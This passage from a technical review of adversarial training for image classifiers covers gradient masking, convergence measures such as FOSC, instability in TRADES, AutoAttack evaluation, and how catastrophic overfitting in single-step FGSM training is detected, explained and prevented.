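A network can be fragile without label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues found no leaking in another network, which they trained with the least-likely-class attack. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 74.5% under that attack but 3.0% under a multi-step version, barely better than an ordinary network's 1.8%. Average accuracy can also hide leaking. An earlier MNIST network leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, but nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that.

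Logging the loss under both FGSM and PGD on the same images is safer than logging it under FGSM alone. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the two losses are similar early in FGSM training but far apart once gradient masking sets in. Gradient masking can end in catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

### Measuring how well the attack has converged

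Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how close an attack is to a local maximum. They named it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a clean image x₀ and the attack's current image xₖ, it is

FOSC(xₖ) = max over x within ε of x₀ of ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x₀, g⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss at xₖ and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear around xₖ. It is never negative, and lower values mean better convergence.

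For example, take two pixels, a budget of 0.03 and a gradient of (4, −2). If the attack has shifted the pixels by (0.03, 0.01), then

FOSC = 0.03 × 6 − (0.03 × 4 − 0.01 × 2) = 0.08

The first pixel is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. Moving the second from 0.01 to −0.03 would raise the loss by about 0.08 and reduce FOSC to zero.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues sorted PGD-10 examples into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss, so FOSC tracked the strength of the attack. It was also more informative than the loss. When they trained networks with different PGD step sizes, the final training losses had almost the same distribution, but the more robust networks had FOSC values closer to zero.

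FOSC was lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so some increase during training is normal. A weak attack early on may even be useful, since replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final network's robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a training method that stops each attack once FOSC falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero as training proceeds.

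A low FOSC does not rule out masking. If a confident network's gradient rounds to zero, FOSC is also zero, even though the attack has not moved the image. In the one-pixel example, FOSC is zero at the top of the bump, where the loss is only 0.3, although the worst-case loss is 3.0. FOSC also grows with the size of the gradient, so a threshold that suits one network may not suit another.

Other measures describe the shape of the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses linearisation error, the difference between the actual loss at a perturbed image and the value predicted from the gradient at the clean image. It can be computed without estimating the worst-case loss. Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) compares the signs of the gradients at different steps of an attack, and low values suggest that the attack keeps changing direction.

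Changes in the gradient's direction between attack steps are, alone, weak evidence of gradient masking. Durgule compared gradients at successive attack steps in the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.76 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with a budget of 0.2, but the second network was far more robust to attacks with a budget of 0.2.

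### Overstated robustness in TRADES

Masking can also occur in multi-step training. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using a ten-step attack and a budget of 8/255. By default, they set β, the weight on the smoothness term (written 1/λ earlier), to 3 and used batches of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. They measured PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch, then tested the best checkpoint with AutoAttack.

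The table compares two runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable run has higher clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy than the regular run, but only about half its accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, found far more errors than PGD-10, which suggests gradient masking. Masking can also bias the choice of checkpoint within a run, because it raises the score used to compare checkpoints.

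Li and colleagues then varied the settings and did ten runs for each combination. They counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points higher than its Square Attack accuracy. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100.

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
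| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A low β, small batches and a high learning rate all made instability more likely. At β = 3, seven or more runs were unstable when the learning rate divided by the batch size was about 0.0004 or higher, and none were when it was 0.0002 or lower. A higher ratio generally makes weight updates noisier, so noise may trigger the instability, but the experiment did not test this directly.

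Runs were also unstable more often on datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10. With β = 1 and batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100 and two of three on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

The constant learning rate probably made the problem more common. When Li and colleagues reduced the rate at epochs 100 and 150, none of the three runs with β = 3 was unstable. All three runs with β = 1 were still unstable, with average accuracies of 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

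#### Diagnosis

In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, FOSC rose sharply from epoch 102 and SGCS changed abruptly, while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. During that epoch, the smoothness term's weight gradient spiked on several batches, while the accuracy term's weight gradient stayed fairly steady.

The gap between clean and adversarial training accuracy also shrank suddenly and was negative in some epochs, meaning the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This also happens in label leaking, but the TRADES attack does not use labels.

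Li and colleagues suspected the attack's objective, which pushes the prediction away from the clean prediction rather than from the label. When they replaced the attack with ordinary PGD-10 and kept the rest of TRADES, the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 points in unstable runs to 4.2, about the same as in regular runs. Clean accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 53.4% in regular runs.

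#### Remedy

Some unstable runs recovered without help. In one, FOSC dropped almost to zero at epoch 142 while clean training accuracy dipped slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the distorted region. Their remedy tries to cause such an update deliberately:

1. Measure FOSC on the validation images after each epoch.
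2. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, do not save that epoch's network as the best checkpoint.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.

| Average accuracy | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular runs | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Unstable runs | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Same seeds with the remedy | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

These averages do not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of rejecting suspect checkpoints. The curves for one seed suggest that the noise matters, because FOSC returned to normal after Li and colleagues added it. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method meant to flatten the loss, did not help. With β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with it, compared with seven without it.

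### Checks and what they cost

Running PGD for more steps is the simplest check, but it often strengthens the attack only a little. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps. Their AutoPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. When progress slows, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. Random restarts help when an attack's success depends on where it begins, as in the one-pixel example.

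Changing the attack's loss function can expose vanishing gradients. For an image with correct class y, the difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by becoming more confident.

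Gradient-free attacks are the most direct test for masking. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates a slope by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly perturbed images. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, from 75% to 10%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, however, there were only 0.2% of images on which SPSA succeeded and PGD failed. This is good evidence that ordinary PGD training does not necessarily cause serious masking.

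AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- AutoPGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models. The robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. AutoAttack combines different attacks because each one can fail badly alone. On one model, AutoPGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by 89 points. The largest overestimate from the targeted DLR attack was less than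 12 points.

The targeted attacks take a lot of compute, and recent work has looked for substitutes that take less. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start with cross-entropy, push the image away from an unlikely class for a few steps, and then switch to DLR. They compare attacks on robust wide residual networks, using one H100 GPU.

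| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Seconds | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 70.3% | 272 | 44.1% | 213 |
| AutoPGD, DLR | 68.2% | 276 | 39.6% | 216 |
| Combined attack | 67.4% | 275 | 38.9% | 215 |
| AutoPGD, targeted DLR | 67.3% | 1,938 | 38.8% | 1,241 |

The combined attack came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack and took about a sixth of the time. But all four attacks use gradients, so their agreement cannot rule out gradient masking. In Li's unstable TRADES run, accuracy was about 19% under AutoPGD but 12% under Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

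Evaluating fewer images for fewer steps also saves time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced AutoAttack that uses a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB. It overstated accuracy by about 0.5 points, which is small compared with the gaps that masking causes. Sampling error is also manageable, since a random sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points at a true accuracy of 25%.

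The costs suggest running different checks at different times.

| Check | Most computation per image | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| FOSC on PGD-10 examples | One gradient beyond PGD-10 | Every epoch |
| FGSM loss against PGD-10 loss | 11 gradients | Every epoch of single-step training |
| PGD-50 with five restarts | 250 gradients | Every few epochs, on a sample |
| AutoPGD with DLR | About 100 gradients | Every few epochs, on a sample |
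| Square Attack | 5,000 forward passes | After a warning sign and before choosing a checkpoint, on a sample |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 forward passes | On the finished model |

In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) similarly uses FOSC as a quick screen before attacks that take more compute, and reports that the screen was right for 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not show how many masked models it missed.

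Several further checks need only ordinary attacks. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies a widely used checklist of these from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Multi-step attacks should be stronger than single-step ones, and attacks that use the network's gradients should be stronger than those that do not. Accuracy should keep falling as the perturbation budget grows, and reach zero when the budget is large enough. Random search should not find errors that gradient attacks miss.

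Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Talluri's review mentions a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises older advice from Carlini and colleagues, which still applies, to check that attacks have converged, use several kinds, and adapt them to the defence. AutoAttack automates the first two steps, but it cannot adapt to the defence because its settings are fixed.

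## Catastrophic overfitting: how robustness collapses within one epoch

In single-step adversarial training, gradient masking can develop so quickly that a network with 45% robust accuracy after one epoch has almost none after the next. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the training attack rather than to the training images, so PGD defeats it on both training and test images.

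### The signature in a training log

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the attack used in training, such as FGSM, together with a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack, such as PGD. Both changes occur on training and test data.

The losses separate in the same way. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, and tested them with FGSM and with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

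| Curve | At the collapse |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | Rises rapidly, to nearly 100% |
| Loss under FGSM | Drops suddenly |
| Accuracy under PGD | Drops suddenly, to 0% |
| Loss under PGD | Rises rapidly |

A network trained with seven-step PGD showed none of these changes, and its curves levelled off. A jump this large in FGSM accuracy is a good reason to run PGD if the learning rate and attack settings have not changed.

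In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) identifies a collapse from a per-epoch log when validation PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. This rule confirms a collapse only three epochs later, and it can miss a slow one. For example, when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained against a one-step version of the DeepFool attack, which adjusts the perturbation size to each image, PGD-10 accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65.

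### An early-stopping check

Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They found that several versions of FGSM training failed in the same way, with accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% even on the training data.

Their check for it therefore needs no held-out images. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped. A batch of 128 images is enough because, at a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 4 points, so sampling noise cannot explain a fall to zero.

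The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. With a random start, FGSM begins at a random point within the budget, as PGD usually does. The last column shows results against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| FGSM training attack | Early stopping | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random start, step of 8/255 | No | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| No random start, step of 8/255 | Yes | 71.1% | 38.9% |
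| Random start, step of 16/255 | No | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | Yes | 70.9% | 40.4% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | No | 83.8% | 46.1% |

Early stopping produced a usable network from each failing run, but both were still 6 or 7 points less robust than the network that never collapsed. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute such shortfalls to insufficient training. The early-stopped networks also had much lower clean accuracy than the collapsed ones, so anyone choosing by clean accuracy alone would pick a network with no robustness.

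### When the collapse comes

The timing depends heavily on the training settings. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also compared FGSM training with and without a random start. All the runs in the table used CIFAR-10.

| Study | No random start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | Epoch 13 | No collapse in 200 epochs |
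| Pan | Epochs 19–21 | Not tested |
| Jia and colleagues | About epoch 20 | About epoch 70 |
| Xie and colleagues | About epoch 30 | About epoch 180 |

A random start delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) reports 25 random-start runs, each with a different seed and planned for 100 epochs. All of them collapsed by epoch 70. A healthy PGD curve halfway through training is therefore weak evidence that a single-step run will stay healthy.

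### Inside the epoch

To see the collapse in more detail, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed a run at epoch 12 and evaluated it batch by batch. Each epoch had 196 batches.

| Batches after resuming | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Effect of FGSM perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Robust | Larger ones do more harm |
| 140–392 | Falls to zero | All sizes lose their effect |
| 392–784 | Stays at zero | Small ones do more harm than large ones |

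The collapse in robustness took about 250 batches, slightly more than one epoch. By the end, FGSM perturbations at 20% of their full size caused more errors than full-size ones. The training attack uses only full-size perturbations, so it missed these errors.

Some collapses are too short to appear in a per-epoch log. Li and colleagues compared two 30-epoch runs with a random start. One collapsed around epoch 26, while the other seemed healthy throughout. When they measured accuracy every ten batches over the last five epochs, they found that the second run had also lost its robustness but recovered within a few batches. They concluded that a random start helps mainly by allowing the network to recover.

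They therefore checked for collapse every 20 batches, using one random validation batch and a threshold of a 10-point drop in accuracy. This catches short collapses but also gives false alarms. With 128 images per check and a true accuracy of 45%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 6 points, so about one comparison in twenty would show a 10-point drop by chance. Using more images, or the same ones each time, would reduce the noise.

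### Current and averaged weights

To study what happens to the weights during the collapse, Pan trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255, following the protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026). Training lasted 100 epochs of 383 batches, with 1,000 images kept for validation. In the per-epoch log, validation PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

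Pan then saved the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. The current weights changed as follows over the interval containing the collapse.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means FGSM no longer moved images towards the errors that PGD-10 found. Training on FGSM examples became much like training on clean images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy. A run with checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches.

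The averaged weights stayed robust throughout this window, with PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% and a cosine of 0.75–0.83. This is partly because the average used β = 0.9995, so after 100 updates the earlier average still makes up 95% of the new one.

Over longer periods, the average often collapses too. Pan examined published curves from the benchmark and found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. In four of them, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven it did not collapse before training ended. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could recover, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights. Jia and colleagues saw the same collapse in FGSM training with a random start. With β = 0.999, the average reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD-50 at its best checkpoint but ended at 0.0%.

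Batch normalisation can also distort the averaged network's curve, because it stores statistics about the network's internal signals that may not suit the averaged weights. The averaged networks scored at chance until Pan recomputed these statistics on 4,096 training images. An averaged network's curve that stays flat at 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, may therefore be a measurement error.

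### A flat path in the training loss

Pan next asked whether the training loss could have warned of the collapse or reversed it. This involved mixing the averaged weights w̄ with the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Pan measured the training objective and PGD-10 accuracy at points along the line from the averaged weights (α = 0) to the current weights (α = 1), making new adversarial examples at each point. Pan used 12 pairs of checkpoints, half from before the collapse and half from after it.

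The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its typical level along every line, but PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value along the lines from after the collapse. From a starting accuracy of 45%, that leaves 10–14%. Most of the drop occurred between about α = 0.6 and α = 0.8. Training loss was no better at the collapsed end of the line than at the robust end.

Pan concludes that the collapse is a drift of the weights in a direction that barely affects the training loss. In one update, the expected change in the weights along a direction v is −η⟨∇L, v⟩, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. If the loss is nearly flat along v, this change is close to zero, so training does not push the weights back.

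The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. The protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which on ten classes raises the lowest possible loss to about 1.44. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.30, so if the measured objective includes the smoothing, the range from guessing to a perfect fit is only 0.86. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change is 0.135, or about a sixth of that range. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, saw FGSM loss drop suddenly at the collapse.

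A flat loss also doesn't explain what moves the weights. Pan suggests random gradient noise, but robustness collapsed within the same three epochs for all three seeds, which is surprisingly regular for random drift, and Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* proposes a different cause, rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, which describes how the loss responds to joint changes in weights and inputs.

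Another of Pan's arguments combines two results that need different assumptions. Pan claims that without a persistent direction, the squared distance the current weights drift grows as σ²T over T steps, while that of their running average shrinks as σ²/T. If the weights follow a random walk, their squared distance does grow as σ²T, but that of their running average also grows, as about σ²T/3. If they fluctuate around a fixed point, the average settles down, but the weights do not drift away. Pan presents the propositions as informal, and the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation.

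The drift seems to involve most of the network. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The eight arrays that changed most accounted for 58% of the squared change and were all in the last two of ResNet-18's four stages, but those stages hold more than 90% of the network's weights, so the change is less concentrated than it seems. This result is therefore compatible with *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the early layers distort first and most.

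### The warning window

Measuring more than once per epoch can reveal early signs of the collapse. When Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only after that. This window is shorter than an epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss it.

Computing the cosine for one batch takes ten or eleven forward-backward passes. FGSM training uses about 100 passes per 50 batches, so checking the cosine once every 50 batches adds roughly a tenth to the computation.

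Fluctuations in the cosine may be an earlier sign. In the two seeds that Pan examined for this, the cosine's variance grew by a factor of 150 to 280 over the last 3,000 batches (almost eight epochs) before the collapse, and successive values became more alike. Two runs are too few to estimate how often the same pattern would appear without a collapse.

Similar measures of variance and correlation did worse when computed per epoch, giving a warning in only 3 of the 11 collapsed benchmark runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy did not work as a warning either, because healthy runs also had gaps of 15 points.

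Individual images also lose their robustness at different times. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and counted an image as lost once PGD-10 fooled the network on it at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. From the beginning, the correct class outscored the best wrong class by a median of only 1.02 on these images, compared with 1.62 on the others. A second run lost the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). But tracking the vulnerable images separately did not give an earlier warning.

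### Cheaper alarms

A weak attack can make a network look more robust while its robustness is collapsing. Pan also tested the networks with PGD-3, using three steps of 2/255. During the collapse, accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the network. Its three steps can move a pixel channel by at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, which is less than the full budget.

A weak attack can still be useful if the log records more than its success rate. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a two-step attack that fooled a collapsing network only 16% of the time, yet the distortion (Euclidean length) of its perturbations fell clearly as the collapse set in. Wong, Rice and Kolter saw a related change in PGD perturbations, which usually push pixels to the edge of the budget but did so less often in a collapsed network.

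Other signals come from the training attack itself. Jia and colleagues tracked its success rate, which they defined as

1 − (accuracy on adversarial examples / accuracy on clean images)

If clean accuracy is 80% and FGSM accuracy is 50%, the rate, which is the fraction of clean accuracy lost under FGSM, is 0.375. If FGSM accuracy then jumps to 76%, the rate falls to 0.05. In the reported runs, the rate dropped sharply at the same time as robust accuracy. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) tracks training images whose loss decreases under the attack instead of increasing. The number of these images also changes sharply when the collapse begins.

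Plain FGSM already computes the network's output on each clean image, so both signals need almost no extra computation. Pan's claim that nothing looks wrong from inside the training loop is therefore too strong. These signals detect a collapse as it happens, but neither study shows that they predict one.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current ones collapse, training can go back to them. Pan's method does this as follows:

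1. After each epoch, measure the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights on the 1,000 validation images.
2. Compare it with the best value so far in the run.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the current weights with their average and continue training.

Under this method, resets are at least three epochs apart and limited to five per run. The benchmark protocol already measures validation PGD-10 accuracy to choose a checkpoint, so the resets add no attack computation.

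Pan based the threshold on earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best. In every collapse Pan observed, it was at least 9.6 points below its best by the first abnormal epoch. Pan set the threshold near the middle of this gap.

Pan built the method on a single-step baseline rather than on plain FGSM training. The baseline uses a random start and two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without resets, it collapsed on two of four CIFAR-10 seeds. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

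| Seed | Without resets | With resets allowed | Resets used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50.7% | 50.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 50.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 50.6% | 4 |
| 3 | About 50.7% | 50.6% | 0 |

The average with resets allowed was 50.45%. Multi-step PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

Only seed 2 provides evidence that resets can rescue a run. It recovered after four resets according to the results table, or three according to the text. For seed 1, the second run stayed robust without using a reset, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements during training changes the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse, which may explain this result.

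### Tests of the reset

Pan tested several changes to the method, mostly on CIFAR-10 runs that were known to collapse.

| Change | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 8 points | 50.6% |
| Threshold of 10 points, same run | 7.9% |
| One reset at epoch 18, with no threshold | 50.0% |
| A change of loss function instead of a reset | 7.1% |
| Continuous weak pull towards the average, five runs | 50.1–50.5% in four, 7.1% in one |
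| Continuous pull 2.5 times as strong | 8.2% |

The first two runs were identical until epoch 18. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already contained too many collapsed weights. A threshold of 3 points was too low and caused two to five unnecessary resets per run, but accuracy was still 49.9–50.5%.

The fixed reset at epoch 18 shows that returning to the average can rescue a run without any collapse detection. A fixed reset is impractical, though, because it requires knowing when the run will collapse. The continuous pull failed in one run because it relied on differences between the two networks' predictions, which stayed small while robustness slowly declined.

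Resets did not fix plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan had measured the flat path. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.3%, about the same as the 37.3% that Pan and Yao reported for plain FGSM with weight averaging and no resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, training reset 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself getting worse. The evidence for the explanation and the evidence for the remedy therefore come from different training methods, because Pan did not repeat the interpolation on the method that resets fixed.

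The resets also failed at times with the penalties in place. One difficult run collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its resets and finished at 7.5%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the final method reached 27.2% and 20.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but never triggered a reset, so those results come from the base method alone.

The number of runs is also small. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, since at that rate four runs in a row would still avoid collapse about 5% of the time.

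### A collapse that PGD-10 missed

Seed 1, one of the two collapsed runs without resets, would not have triggered a reset. Its validation PGD-10 accuracy was 59.2%, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was a healthy 0.85. But its test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. The clearest warning in the ordinary curves was the rise in clean accuracy to 92.6%, compared with about 80% for the robust networks.

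Pan attributes this to the network having memorised the validation distribution. But the network did not train on the validation images, and the comparison changes both the images and the attack. Alternatively, misleading gradients may have made PGD-10 less effective on all images, while the stronger attacks succeeded despite them.

A result from Pan and Yao supports the second possibility. They trained three CIFAR-10 networks with ELLE, a single-step method designed to keep the loss locally linear, and evaluated them on the same test images.

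| Attack | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.7% | 3.5 points |
| PGD-50 | 47.2% | 8.8 points |
| AutoAttack | 32.5% | 25.3 points |

The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two networks near 47% and one near 3%. The PGD-10 spread is small enough that all three must have scored above 45%. At least one ELLE network therefore looked robust to PGD-10 on test images but not to AutoAttack, and memorised validation images cannot explain that. Running PGD-10 on the test images and AutoAttack on the validation images would show whether the same is true of Pan's network.

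## What causes catastrophic overfitting and what prevents it

FGSM training works only while one gradient step still finds harmful perturbations. An account of catastrophic overfitting must explain how that step fails and why training leads the network to weights where it fails. Pan's weight drift concerns the second point. Other researchers have studied the shape of the loss, the features in the data and the content of the perturbations, and most remedies follow from one of these ideas.

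### Loss of local linearity

If the loss is linear within the budget, its gradient is the same everywhere and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

GA = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

Here η is random noise, uniform within the budget, and a value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction.

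They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, the following changed on test images.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been almost as effective as PGD's many. Alignment was already 0.85 in the untrained network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that it is at least 0.5 in a very wide, randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer, for any perturbation budget. This high initial alignment helps explain why FGSM training starts well.

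The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, trained with a budget of 10/255. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, which detects edges and amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

In such a network, a patch of the image contributes to the gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. With one filter and outgoing weights of equal size, gradient alignment is

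n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy)

where n_clean and n_noisy count the patches with positive output on the clean and noisy images, and n_both counts those with positive output on both. Suppose 2 of 100 patches are active on the clean image and noise raises this to 50, including the original 2. Alignment is then 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. FGSM takes its step using the gradient through 2 patches and misses the 48 others that a small change would activate.

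Alignment and robustness fell together, so these measurements alone can't show which caused the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion provided better evidence when they added a penalty that keeps alignment high and the collapse did not happen. However, Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found with a simple network that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also couldn't find particular filters responsible in deep networks, and they did not explain why training makes the loss less linear.

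### Distorted decision boundaries

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports that a collapsed network often classifies both the clean image and the fully perturbed image correctly, but misclassifies some image between them along the FGSM step. Training only on full-size perturbations misses these errors.

Kim and colleagues measured this as distortion. Distortion is the share of images that the network gets wrong somewhere along the step, out of those it gets right at both ends. They tested 100 points along each step. If a network is right at both ends for 800 images and wrong in between for 600 of them, its distortion is 0.75.

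They followed a CIFAR-10 network through 200 epochs of FGSM training with a random start:

- At epoch 22, distortion appeared and accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply.
- From about epoch 45 to epoch 72, distortion disappeared and robustness returned.
- After that, distortion came back and the network never recovered.

Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES showed no distortion at any point. During the final collapse, the input gradient also grew to about 35 times its earlier size.

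Distortion implies a loss of linearity. If every class score changed linearly along the step, a correct class with the highest score at both ends would also have the highest score everywhere in between. A loss of linearity does not imply distortion, because scores can curve without crossing, which may be why some networks with low linearity stay robust. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that training for a more linear loss also removes the distorted intervals, which supports the connection.

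Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the change as a new decision boundary that forms around the perturbed points. It may not form around all images at once. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 images grouped by the size of their input gradients. As the attack's step size increased, the groups with large gradients collapsed first, and their loss was highest in the middle of the perturbation budget.

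Kim and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method:

1. Compute the FGSM perturbation for an image.
2. Test the clean image and a few evenly spaced points along the perturbation, for example three.
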